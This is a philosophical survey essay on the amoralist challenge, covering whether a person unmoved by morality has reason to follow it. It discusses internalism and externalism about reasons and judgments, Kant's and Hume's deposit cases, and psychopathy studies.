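# The Amoralist Challenge: Can Someone Who Does Not Care About Morality Be Rationally Required to Follow It?

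## The amoralist and the argument

An amoralist is a person who understands moral demands but is unmoved by them. Such a person can follow the point when told that a promise binds or that a stranger needs help, and can usually predict what other people will call right or wrong. The amoralist challenge arises because most people suppose both that morality applies to everyone, whether or not they care about it, and that what a person has reason to do depends somehow on what that person wants or values. If both are true, it is hard to see what reason an amoralist could have to do what morality demands, or what mistake, if any, the amoralist makes by ignoring it.

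PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, defines an amoralist as someone who can judge "It is morally obligatory for me to do F" without any motivation to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether that combination is consistent with logic, with the nature of judgment, or merely with the laws of nature that govern human minds. Some hold that a person who stays unmoved does not really judge the act obligatory, but only repeats a word that other people use. Defining the amoralist in terms of understanding leaves that dispute open and is enough to raise the question about reasons.

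John Tilley (2009), in *Dismissive Replies to “Why Should I Be Moral?”*, gives one of the fuller descriptions of an amoralist, whom he calls Al. Al believes that the duties to be fair, honest and cooperative are universal and objective, so everyone has them, whatever they want. He knows that these duties rule out many deeds from which he could profit, undetected, at other people's expense. He feels no sympathy and no pangs of conscience. He asks for a reason to be moral because he sometimes wonders whether his doubts are well founded. Telling Al that being immoral is wrong would not help, because he could have predicted that answer and wants a demonstration that the wrongness is a reason for him. Showing that people do better collectively if they are moral would not help either, since Al can grant this and still ask why he should be one of the moral ones.

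An amoralist need not ask for a justification of morality, though. *Amoralism and the Justification of Morality* (2001), a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, distinguishes a "principled objector" from an "amoralist from indifference" and argues that neither is best understood as demanding one. That is surely right about the indifferent amoralist, since a man who does not care about morality may not care about moral philosophy either. Other people can still ask what reasons he has, and the answer does not depend on whether it interests him.

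### Some neighbors of the amoralist

An immoralist opposes morality. In *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, Danielle Bromwich discusses Eugenie, a character the philosopher Richard Joyce borrowed from the Marquis de Sade. Eugenie has a careful moral upbringing until a pair of libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. She cares a great deal about morality, but she opposes it. Bromwich finds a person with a basic desire to do evil harder to believe in than one who is unmoved by moral judgments. Andreas Pantazatos makes much the same distinction in *Motivation, Moral Judgement, and the Justification of Morality* (2007). He says an immoralist treats the wrongness of an act as a reason to do it, while an amoralist gives it no weight either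 way.

Weakness of will is also a different failure, because the weak-willed person does care but gives way to something stronger. One everyday example that Bromwich collects from the debate is that of two co-workers who start an affair although both believe that cheating on their partners is wrong. If they hesitated or felt guilty, their belief did motivate them, but not enough, and they are not amoralists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) accordingly describes the amoralist as an apparently rational and *strong-willed* individual who seems to make moral judgments and stays indifferent.

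Another of Bromwich's examples is a mother with postpartum depression who firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to feed it regularly. Depression of this kind can take away a person's motivation to do anything, including things she wants for her own sake. In *The amoralist*, a chapter of his book *Morality*, Bernard Williams (1993) distinguishes two ways of asking "Why should I do anything?", one expressing despair and the other defiance. He doubts that anyone could argue the despairing man into caring about something, and thinks that the man needs help or hope instead. The amoralist, by contrast, wants things, makes plans and carries them out, so some kinds of reasons plainly apply to him. The puzzle is whether moral reasons do.

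People also confuse the amoralist with the egoist. A philosophical egoist holds the theory that each person has reason to do only what serves their own interest. An amoralist needs no theory and need not be selfish. Jonathan Glover (1999), in *Humanity*, points out that amoralists may have generous impulses and care about other people while doubting that they *ought* to do anything for them. Joel Marks, in *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*, a magazine column on why he gave up morality, likewise denies that this made him an egoist.

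Glover and Marks, however, both use "amoralist" to mean a skeptic, someone who doubts that moral claims have anything behind them. Tilley's Al is harder to answer because he already believes there are objective moral duties. A perfect proof that such duties exist would answer the skeptic directly, but Al would learn nothing new from it.

The figure of the amoralist is as old as Thrasymachus, who praises injustice in Plato's *Republic*. Another character, Glaucon, renews his case with the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce a queen, kill her husband and take the throne. Neither "immoralist" nor "amoralist" quite fits Thrasymachus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Callicles and Thrasymachus*, because he attacked justice, and Greek had no word that corresponds neatly to "morality".

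### The unrecorded deposit

Wrongdoing can be safe even without a magic ring. Suppose a man is holding 10,000 in cash for a friend, who dies and leaves no record of it. The man knows who the heirs are, that they need the money, and that morality requires him to hand it over. Nobody else knows the money exists. He does not care about the heirs or about what morality requires, and he keeps the money.

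Immanuel Kant discusses nearly the same case in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. He imagines that he has adopted the maxim, or personal principle of action, of increasing his fortune by every safe means, and that he holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no writing about it. He asks whether the maxim could serve as a law for everyone and answers that it could not. A law allowing everyone to deny a deposit that no one can prove would "annihilate itself," because there would be no more deposits. The heirs and their needs play no part in Kant's argument. It is less clear whether the argument gives the man in the case above a reason to give up the deposit. He may agree that his principle could not be a law for everyone and still ask why that should matter to him, since he only wants to keep this one deposit.

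David Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, starts from a loan that the lender wants back and asks, "What reason or motive have I to restore the money?" He thinks a regard for justice is a good enough answer for someone brought up to have one, but unintelligible to someone who was not. So he considers other motives and rejects each of them. He rejects self-interest and concern for reputation because honesty would then stop wherever they stopped. He rejects the public interest because the loan may be secret, and then the public has no stake in it. He rejects kindness to the lender because the lender may be an enemy, or a miser who can make no use of the money. Hume wanted to show that justice arises from education and human conventions, but his list of motives can also be used to construct the hard case. Secrecy rules out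 reputation and the public interest, and the man's indifference to the heirs rules out kindness. Hume adds that no moralist would say that the obligation ends because the loan was secret.

### Reasons, requirements and three questions

Asking what reason the man has to return the money can mean asking for a normative reason or a motivating reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act. A motivating reason is the consideration a person actually acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If the minister introduces it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit, that profit is her motivating reason, and it does nothing to justify the tax.

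Motivating and normative reasons can each occur without the other. In Derek Parfit's example, someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason to jump but no normative reason. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, there is a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate the jumper. By stipulation, the man with the deposit has no motivating reason to return the money. It does not follow that he has no normative reason to return it, unless a further argument links the two kinds of reason. From here on, "reason" means the normative kind.

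Requirements also come in two kinds. A hypothetical requirement applies to a person because of some aim they have. Kant's example is that someone who would like to eat bread should devise a mill, advice that no longer applies if the person doesn't want bread. A categorical requirement applies whatever the person's aims. "Return the money" looks categorical, since nobody would withdraw it on learning that the man was indifferent. But a requirement can apply to everyone and still leave open whether anyone should heed it. The rules of chess apply to a player who would love to move a rook diagonally, and the rules of etiquette apply to a guest who despises them, a comparison that the philosopher Philippa Foot made famous. Morality must have something more, usually called authority, if it is to settle, or help to settle, what a person should do.

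Writers on the amoralist often fail to separate three questions. The first two are whether the man has any reason to return the money and whether that reason is decisive. In the encyclopedia's example, a person has a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone, and what the person ought to do depends on which reason outweighs the other. Similarly, the heirs' need might be a reason for the man to return the money while his wish for a new car is a reason to keep it. Showing that he has the first reason would not by itself show that he ought to give up the car. Tilley notes that Al, too, would want to know the weight of any reason he was shown.

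The remaining question is whether the man is irrational if he keeps the money, which is harder to show than that he has a reason to return it. A rational requirement is a demand that one cannot knowingly fail to meet without being irrational. For example, someone is irrational if he intends to catch a train and knows he must leave now to catch it, but does not intend to leave now. Parfit's jumper fails to respond to a reason without being irrational, because he does not know about the ice. The man with the deposit knows the relevant facts, but giving no weight to the heirs' need might still be a fault of some other kind, such as callousness, and his beliefs and intentions might be consistent with one another. A philosopher can therefore hold that the man has a decisive reason to return the money but is not irrational if he keeps it. Showing that he acts wrongly is a separate task, and it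 establishes that he has a reason to return the money only if there is always a reason not to act wrongly.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The dispute depends on four claims, including that last "only if", and each is quite appealing.

- Universality claim: some moral requirements bind everyone, whatever they care about.
- Moral rationalism: morality requires a person to do something only if that person has a normative reason to do it.
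- Reasons internalism: a person has a reason to do something only if it connects, through sound deliberation, with what that person already cares about.
- Indifference claim: there could be a person whom no sound deliberation from present concerns would lead to care about a given moral demand.

The universality claim is appealing because people do not excuse wrongdoers for lacking the right desires. Moral rationalism is appealing because it sounds odd to insist that a man must return the money and then concede that he has no reason to return it. Reasons internalism rests on the thought, which Williams developed into an argument, that a person's reason to act must be something that could lead that person to act. That a restaurant serves enormous onion rings is a reason to go there for someone who would enjoy them, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason for someone with no interest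 in food, company or anything else the visit might offer. The indifference claim is plausible because sound deliberation corrects false beliefs and bad reasoning, and the man with the deposit seems to have neither.

We can apply the four claims to him, assuming that the duty to hand over a dead friend's money is one of the requirements that bind everyone.

1. Morality requires the man to give the heirs the money, whatever he cares about (universality claim).
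2. He therefore has a normative reason to give it to them (moral rationalism).
3. Giving it to them therefore connects, through sound deliberation, with something that he already cares about (reasons internalism).
4. But he could be a person whom no sound deliberation would lead to care about this demand (indifference claim), and by the terms of the case nothing else he cares about speaks for returning the money.
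5. Then giving the heirs the money does not connect, through sound deliberation, with anything he cares about, which contradicts step 3.

The details of the case matter at step 4. A man who is unmoved by a moral demand can still have a reason, by the internalist's test, to comply with it, because complying happens to serve him. He might hope to marry one of the heirs, or worry that the friend told somebody. A reason of that kind would satisfy moral rationalism as stated, so the case includes secrecy and indifference to the heirs to rule out such reasons. The argument does not require that such a man exist. The other three claims are meant to hold for every possible person, so a merely possible one is enough to challenge them.

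Any three of the four claims are consistent, so philosophers can agree that the argument is valid and still disagree about which claim to reject.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), its entry on internal and external reasons, calls a close relative of this argument the "Central Problem" and credits it with motivating much ethical theory since the 1940s. The entry calls the universality claim "Moral Absolutism", a term that here does not mean that moral rules have no exceptions. Its example is Hitler's order of genocide, which was wrong even if it served some of his desires and thwarted none. The entry replaces reasons internalism with a simpler thesis, the Humean Theory of Reasons, according to which a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of their desires. The indifference claim then hardly needs stating, since people can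 clearly lack a particular desire.

The version with sound deliberation does need it, because deliberation can change what people want. Michael Smith and Richard Joyce both tie a person's reasons to what that person would desire if they were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among their desires. Smith expects everyone who went through this process to end up with the same desires, whereas Joyce thinks the result depends on the desires they started with. If Smith is right, the man with the deposit would want to return it after thinking clearly enough, but on Joyce's view he may still not want to.

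So Smith's reply to the argument rejects the indifference claim. Christine Korsgaard's does too, but for a different reason. She holds that being rational involves acting on general principles that express a person's conception of who he or she is, and that any agent who met the conditions of rationality would be moved in the same way as any other. According to such replies, the man has a reason to return the money but has not seen what his own concerns, or his own agency, commit him to.

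Many philosophers prefer to reject reasons internalism. These reasons externalists hold that some reasons apply to people whatever they care about. On their view, the heirs' need gives the man a reason to hand over the money, and his indifference is a failure to respond to that reason. Foot, in the 1970s, and later David Brink instead rejected moral rationalism. They could say that the man acts wrongly but may have no reason to act otherwise.

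That leaves the universality claim, which philosophers have abandoned in two ways. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman hold that people's moral duties vary with their contingent characteristics, so a man with sufficiently alien concerns may not have this duty. J. L. Mackie and Joyce defend error theory, which holds that moral claims presuppose reasons that apply regardless of what anyone cares about, and that no such reasons exist. On this view, morality does not require anyone to return a deposit, whether or not he cares about morality.

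### Two theses called internalism

Reasons internalism is often confused with judgment internalism, the claim that anyone who sincerely judges an act morally required is necessarily at least somewhat moved to do it. Bromwich illustrates judgment internalism with a friend who cannot decide whether to vote. Just before the polls close, you persuade him that he morally ought to. He then says he is going home to bed and doesn't see why knowing he ought to vote should give him any motive to do it. Most people would be baffled, and a judgment internalist explains their bafflement by denying that he has sincerely made the judgment.

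Judgment internalism is about what happens in a person who makes a moral judgment, while reasons internalism is about which reasons a person has, including reasons the person has never considered. If judgment internalism is true, the man with the deposit, who feels no pull to return the money, does not sincerely judge that he must return it. That does not settle whether he has a reason to return it. None of the four claims is about judgments, so the contradiction would also arise for a man who had never formed an opinion about deposits. Tilley's discussion of Al illustrates this. Tilley rejects judgment internalism, but he invites its defenders to put quotation marks around "believes" wherever he writes that Al believes he has duties, and Al's question still arises after that change.

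Some writers also use "reasons internalism" for moral rationalism, or for something close to it. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post, attacks "moral reasons internalism", by which it means the view that the concept of morality itself guarantees a reason to be moral. The post argues that "Why should I be moral?" is an intelligible question, and that the question would not make sense if the concept already contained the answer. If this is right, it shows only that moral requirements are not linked to reasons by definition. As one reader replied, the link might hold on other grounds, for instance because acting morally always satisfies some desire that everyone has. Moral rationalism, as it figures in the four claims, requires only that the link hold, whether or not it holds by definition.

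## Judging an act wrong without being moved

Suppose the man with the deposit tells a friend, "I ought to give the heirs that money," and goes on keeping it. He feels no guilt or reluctance, and he doesn't wish he were the sort of person who would. Judgment internalists think he cannot mean what he says, while judgment externalists think he can mean it and not care.

### The collector at the door

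The best-known case for judgment internalism comes from Michael Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson 2016) begins with his example. Smith is at home with a friend while a charity, World Vision, is collecting door to door for famine relief. He is unsure whether to give, and the friend persuades him that he should. If the collector then knocks, we expect Smith to give, and if he doesn't, we want a special explanation, such as a second change of mind or weakness of will. If the friend had only persuaded him that a gift would help World Vision, or that good manners called for one, we would not be puzzled when he didn't give.

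People's motivation also changes when their moral opinions change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who joins protests outside an abortion clinic until Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. Anyone who knew Jones would expect her to stop going. Smith's explanation is that moral judgments motivate by their nature.

Internalists usually claim only that judging an act wrong brings *some* motivation, so weakness of will does not refute them. The motivation need not concern the act itself. *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (Lenman, 1999) points out that someone who thinks swearing is wrong might refrain from it, try to break the habit, or merely bring up his children not to swear. Lenman would even count a wish to have the right desire. So a man who kept the deposit but taught his children to return what they borrow would not be a complete amoralist.

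But the internalist also says that the link is *necessary*. No number of people like Jones could establish that, because a single possible exception would refute it. Externalists agree that the link is reliable. David Brink, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), suggests that if sympathy is a deep part of human nature, as Hume thought, most people will want to do what they believe morality requires. We would then expect Smith to give to the collector even if a different sort of person could agree with every word and still give nothing.

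### Why it matters whether the link is necessary

Many philosophers accept the Humean theory of motivation, according to which a belief can move a person to act only with the help of a desire. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of two shopping lists helps to explain why. A shopper uses his list to decide what to put in the cart, and a detective following him writes down what he puts there. If the detective's list doesn't match the cart, he should correct the list, whereas the shopper should change what is in the cart. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's, and it would be odd if merely recording that there is butter in the cart made anyone want to put it there.

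Adding judgment internalism gives a short argument, which the encyclopedia takes from Russ Shafer-Landau:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, to some extent, to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate nor produce anything that does.
3. So moral judgments are not beliefs.

The conclusion is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are attitudes more like desires than beliefs. If it is right, for the man to judge "I ought to return the money" is already to favor returning it, not to describe a fact about his situation that he might notice and ignore. Faraci and McPherson mention that one could avoid this conclusion by holding that moral judgments are beliefs and that everybody wants to do what they ought. But anyone who holds this has to explain why everybody *must* have that desire.

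The argument depends on the claim that moral judgments necessarily motivate. In *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, Eggers observes that Hume, whose work inspired the argument, seems to have been making an empirical point about human psychology, while its contemporary defenders make a conceptual one. If moral judgments only usually motivate people, a belief together with a common desire is enough to explain it. This is why philosophers who think moral judgments are beliefs have been so interested in the amoralist.

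### Patrick cannot be bothered

Brink argues that we can conceive of someone who makes moral judgments but is indifferent to them, and that such people exist. Lenman answers that such an amoralist is conceivable only if externalism is true, so Brink cannot use the amoralist to prove externalism, and the two seem to be at an impasse.

In *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999), Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tried to break the deadlock by describing a case only in terms of what an observer could see and hear. In Bromwich's retelling, Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. She meets Patrick, who could do the same at no apparent risk, and appeals to his compassion. He wearily replies that he has no inclination to concern himself with the plight of strangers. She tells him that helping is his moral obligation and a way of fighting an enormous injustice. He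 agrees but still can't be bothered. She points out that he would lose almost nothing by helping, and he says that isn't really the issue. Afterwards he shows no regret.

An internalist can say that Patrick doesn't sincerely agree, or that he has some faint motivation that never shows. An externalist can say that he does agree but has no desire to be moral. Svavarsdóttir finds the externalist's explanation more plausible, but her argument does not rest on that. She explains in a reply to critics (2001) that internalists are committed to dismissing the externalist's explanation as incoherent before anyone has looked at the evidence. Anyone who dismisses an apparently reasonable explanation in this way needs to defend doing so, and the defense can't be that internalism is true.

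Bromwich replies with the case of Patrick's twin sister Patricia, who hears the same appeal, agrees and helps. Bromwich argues that here the externalist is the one who must rule out an explanation, namely that Patricia's judgment was bound to motivate her. I don't think the cases are parallel. An externalist can accept that Patricia's judgment moved her without help from any other desire, as Shafer-Landau believes moral beliefs often do, and deny only that it had to. The internalist must deny that Patrick, as the externalist describes him, is even possible.

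Another critic, Robert Johnson, predicts that Virginia would go back over the injustices one by one, as though Patrick had not yet accepted her judgment. He concludes that we can't really think Patrick has accepted it. Svavarsdóttir replies that many of us just give up on people like Patrick. If Virginia does go on, she may be hoping that some detail will finally move him.

### Moral words in inverted commas

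R. M. Hare had earlier explained people like Patrick by pointing out that we sometimes use moral words to report what other people think. In print, we can mark this use with inverted commas. Faraci and McPherson's example is "Around here, 'justice' involves a remarkable number of public beatings." In the encyclopedia's example, an unrepentant criminal who wants a lighter sentence tells the judge with feigned remorse that what he did was "wrong". Perhaps the man with the deposit means only that most people would call it wrong to keep the money. That would be a remark about society, which he could make without wanting to return anything.

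Some amoralists probably do talk this way, but it is less clear that they all must. Patrick was discussing what he was obliged to do, and nobody had mentioned what other people think. An amoralist might also disagree with public opinion. Suppose everyone else in the man's town thinks that whoever holds an unrecorded deposit may keep it, and he thinks they are mistaken. He can hardly be reporting their view. Lenman answers that an amoralist may think he understands a society's moral code better than its members do, just as an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do. This works if the man is drawing out what the townspeople's other principles imply. It works much less well if he thinks those principles are wrong too, though Lenman would then wonder what the man could mean by "wrong".

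Lenman has a more interesting argument, about a planet called Amorality. Its inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Their universities have morality departments, where "moral scientists" carefully record the facts, but nobody lets the results affect what they want or do. Lenman finds this story preposterous, and thinks externalists have no good explanation of why it is. His own explanation is that inverted-commas judgments depend on real ones. If everybody used "good" to mean "what other people call good", the word would mean nothing, because each person would be referring to the others without end.

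An externalist might reply that if the scientists' findings matched our own moral judgments, the scientists would have been studying goodness. Lenman compares them to scientists from a species that doesn't eat, who study a property that all and only delicious foods happen to have. Human chefs would want to read their papers, but these scientists would not be judging anything delicious, since they have no concept of deliciousness.

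This seems to show that moral language needs some people who care, but I doubt it shows that every speaker has to. Lying similarly depends on honesty, because nobody could lie successfully in a world where no one had ever spoken sincerely. It doesn't follow that every liar is partly sincere. Patrick may have learned the word "obligation" from people who let it guide their conduct, and may now use it with the same meaning they do.

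Some internalists have moved to roughly this position. Jon Tresan has considered a version on which a person's belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in their community. Others look to the person's own history. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who works for the sick and poor for twenty years because she thinks she ought to, then decides she has done enough and loses the motivation, but still thinks she ought to go on. "Deferred" internalism still counts her judgment as moral because it is connected to earlier judgments that did motivate her.

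These views avoid the counterexamples by accepting that such cases are possible. If it is enough that his neighbors care, the man with the deposit can sincerely judge that he ought to return the money and feel nothing, as the externalist said. The argument for non-cognitivism also no longer works, since its first step was that everyone who makes a moral judgment is motivated by it.

### Moved, or else irrational

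On Smith's own version, which he calls the practicality requirement, someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This allows for the mother with postpartum depression, whose judgment is sincere but whose depression interferes with its effect on her motivation. Amoralists, by contrast, try to make moral judgments and fail, according to Smith.

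To defend this, he compares amoralists, in *The Moral Problem*, to a person blind from birth who can reliably tell colors apart by some means and applies color words as accurately as anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether she has fully mastered the word "red", since she has never seen the color. So using "wrong" accurately does not by itself prove that an amoralist has mastered the word.

Bromwich makes a similar point without relying on anything special to colors or morals. Externalists say that amoralists understand moral terms because amoralists apply them to the right things, and she objects that internalists don't share this view of understanding. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Tyler Burge, Albert can pick out sofas as well as anybody, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most would collapse if people sat on them. He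 can identify sofas without understanding what a sofa is.

I think Smith and Bromwich are right that accurate use is not enough. But in both comparisons it is easy to say what is missing. The blind woman doesn't know what red looks like, and Albert doesn't know what sofas are for. Patrick seems to know that obligations are supposed to guide action, that people resent those who ignore them, and that he is ignoring one. Bromwich concedes that an amoralist, unlike Albert, may have nothing odd to say. She replies that internalists can use their other commitments to explain why someone who isn't motivated hasn't made the judgment. Some internalists think that moral judgments are desire-like states, and others think that moral beliefs motivate by themselves.

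That is a fair defense of internalism, but it creates a problem for the non-cognitivist. If the reason for denying that Patrick makes a moral judgment is that moral judgments are desire-like, internalism can't then be used as a premise in an argument that they are desire-like. Bromwich claims only to have removed an obstacle to believing internalism, and she may have done that.

The conditional version has its own problem, because "practically irrational" is hard to define. Christine Korsgaard lists rage, passion, depression, distraction, grief and illness among the things that can stop people from responding to reasons. Milevski objects in *The challenge of amoralism* that such lists have no clear end. Defining an irrational person as anyone in whom something blocks the link between judgment and motivation would reduce the practicality requirement to the claim that judgments motivate people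 except when they don't. Bromwich thinks Smith conceded too much by weakening the thesis at all.

### Is the amoralist inconsistent?

Milevski defends the unconditional version. A true amoralist would have to make a sincere moral judgment, be competent with moral concepts, and be completely unmoved by it. He argues that nobody can consistently meet all three conditions.

Milevski first says that a sincere assertion requires assent, so I can't sincerely assert that I ought to do something if I don't accept it in my own mind. Few would dispute that. He then connects assent with motivation. Peter persuades Michael, who eats meat, that eating animal products is wrong. Michael says that he honestly thinks he should stop, given the evidence, but that the evidence gives him no motivation at all to do so. Milevski finds this as self-defeating as saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it." He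 concludes that if the evidence doesn't motivate Michael at all, Michael must admit that he doesn't assent.

The comparison with rain seems to me to fail. Someone who says it is raining but denies believing it takes two attitudes to the same question. Michael's evidence, perhaps about animal suffering, bears on whether he should stop eating meat, and his not being moved is a further fact about him. His judgment and his lack of motivation conflict only if assenting to a moral judgment already involves being motivated, which is what the internalist is supposed to prove.

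Milevski anticipates this charge and answers that externalists have no independent grounds for thinking that assent can occur without motivation, because no one can establish that a person entirely lacks motivation. People misreport their motives. Psychologists measure motivation by how fast, how hard and how persistently people act, and those measures can't detect a motive that never leads to action. He is right about the difficulty, but it doesn't show that complete indifference is impossible, and it is a problem for internalists too. Smith's argument relied on what we would expect a newly persuaded man to do when the collector knocks. If motivation can be too faint to show in anything a person does, we can't infer from the man's conduct that every moral judgment comes with some motivation.

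### The mercenary

Zangwill (2008) thinks philosophers have spent too long on imaginary people with no moral concern. His paper *The indifference argument* starts instead from the fact that people who share the same moral beliefs care about them to different degrees. He once met a mercenary on vacation, an articulate and cheerful man who insisted that his work was genuinely wrong, and not just conventionally "wrong", but wasn't very concerned about it. Another example is a drunk driver who had killed two girls and told the police to look at the state of his car. The last is Zangwill himself, who cares less about morality before his morning coffee than later in the day, though his opinions about right and wrong haven't changed.

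The simplest explanation, he argues, is that moral beliefs motivate us through a separate desire that varies in strength. The mercenary's moral motivation is strikingly weak in the first place, so it is not enough to say that some stronger desire wins. That might explain Philippa Foot's hosts, who know they ought not to give their guests so much to drink but do it anyway because they care about being good hosts.

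Zangwill considers both of the usual replies. He compares an internalist who tells the mercenary that he doesn't really believe his work is wrong, or that deep down he does care, to the psychological egoist who finds a hidden selfish motive behind every act of kindness. The mercenary was also not depressed, enraged or confused. A philosopher can adopt a richer notion of rationality on which his indifference is irrational, but the mercenary might be indifferent to being rational in that sense, and we would still need to explain his indifference. Zangwill doubts that the explanation is a failure of reason, since people like this say they don't give a damn.

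I find this persuasive against Smith's conditional version and less so against the modest unconditional one. The evidence is a conversation, a newspaper report and one man's introspection, and Zangwill says he could find no quantitative research. Studies of psychopathy and brain injury, which come next, bear on the extreme cases. Also, a man who isn't very concerned may still be a little concerned, and most internalists require no more than that. Zangwill answers that internalists should make the strength of a person's motivation proportional to the confidence of the judgment. His coffee example is a problem for anyone who accepts this claim, but an internalist can reject it.

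### Is wanting to be moral a fetish?

If Patrick lacks a desire that other people have, we should be able to say what it is a desire for. Smith thinks externalists can't give a good answer. Good people's motivation changes whenever their moral judgments change, and according to Smith, externalists can explain this only by a desire to do whatever happens to be right. On this account, a good person who comes to think she should give a deposit to the heirs would want to do it because it is right, and would care about the heirs only as a means to doing what is right. Smith calls this "a fetish or moral vice", because he thinks good people care directly about other people, fairness and honesty.

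Svavarsdóttir accepts that good people desire to be moral but denies that this is their only desire. Someone can want to do the right thing and also care about the heirs for their own sake. The desire to be moral may explain how she goes from judging that she should return the money to wanting to return it, even if she never thinks "it's the right thing to do". It may also lead her to care about the heirs, and that concern can then continue without it. This seems a sufficient answer to Smith, since there is nothing objectionable about wanting to do right before being sure what that is.

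R. Jay Wallace (2001) agrees with Svavarsdóttir that Patrick is possible, but worries that her account makes the desire to be moral look optional, like a taste for clams. Some people have it and others don't, and her account doesn't explain why anyone should. Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire can be psychologically optional and still be one that we ought to have. Similarly, someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, ought to conclude *q*, even though he might not. She adds that an account of what moves people isn't meant to establish whether they are right to be moved.

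### What Patrick might be denying

Wallace distinguishes two versions of Patrick's story. In the first, Patrick accepts that he is obliged to help and that this counts strongly in favor of helping, but he still isn't moved. He is then irrational, because he fails to respond to something he himself regards as a reason. In the second, Patrick accepts that he is obliged to help but denies that the obligation gives him any reason to do it. Wallace thinks this second Patrick sounds more like Svavarsdóttir's cynic, and he doesn't think such a person is making a simple conceptual mistake.

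Such a person isn't obviously irrational either. Wallace uses an example like one of T. M. Scanlon's, about a man in mid-career who doesn't accept that he has any reason to save for retirement. If he does have a reason, he is imprudent, but he isn't acting against his own view of what he should do. Similarly, the man with the deposit can consistently call it wrong to keep the money and not see that as a reason to give it up.

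If judgment internalism were true, the man who keeps the money would be no easier to criticize. If Hare is right, the man has never judged that he ought to return it, so keeping it doesn't go against any judgment of his own. Whether the heirs' need is a reason for him to hand it over would still be an open question, and the truth of externalism wouldn't settle it either. Wallace accepts that Patrick can sincerely judge that he is obliged to help and not be moved at all, and he also believes that the obligation gives Patrick a reason, whatever Patrick thinks about it.

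## Psychopathy, brain injury and surveys: are there real amoralists?

Philosophers looking for a real amoralist usually point to psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, callousness, lack of guilt and antisocial behavior. Researchers often measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, devised by the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare). A clinician interviews the person, reads their records and scores a list of traits, including lack of remorse or guilt. Someone with a high score therefore doesn't seem to care much about having done wrong, but the score doesn't measure whether they judge anything to be wrong. A judgment internalist can say that a psychopath who calls theft wrong doesn't mean it.

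### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested psychopaths with a task first used on children. Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three accept talking in class if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting or pulling hair would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Blair gave stories about both kinds of act to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths tended not to draw the distinction, and they were less likely to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

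Blair had expected psychopaths to treat hitting as only a breach of the local rules. Instead they treated talking in class as wrong no matter what the teacher said. He suggested that men who hoped for release wanted to show that they had learned the rules, and were strict about everything because they couldn't tell which rules were the moral ones. That may be right, but a man who could tell the difference would have the same motive to condemn everything if he wanted to impress the staff.

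Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed the motive to call every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick out which ones. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

However, IQ and some facets of psychopathy did help explain performance. The emotional traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse, matter most to the question of amoralism, since an impulsive thief who feels guilty is not an amoralist. Aharoni and his colleagues gave good reason to reject the claim that psychopaths in general can't recognize moral wrongs, but the least remorseful prisoners may still be somewhat worse at it.

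### Knowing without caring

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser concluded in 2010 that psychopaths may know right from wrong but not care about it. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In some dilemmas, one could save several people by an impersonal act, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley toward one person. In others, one had to do the harm by hand, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, and their judgments did not differ significantly. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths.

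The study is too weak to show that psychopaths are amoralists. The psychopaths were on average more willing to do harm in 8 of the 11 hands-on dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people. With only 14 psychopaths, it is hard to tell a real difference from chance. Participants also answered the question "Would you do it?", and people sometimes do what they think is wrong. A second questionnaire came closer to measuring moral judgment by asking how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. The psychopaths scored about the same as everyone else, but a prisoner can learn which answers people like to hear. The researchers also did not measure how much any participant wanted to do what he had called right. They inferred indifference from the men's crimes, their checklist scores and their flat response to stress.

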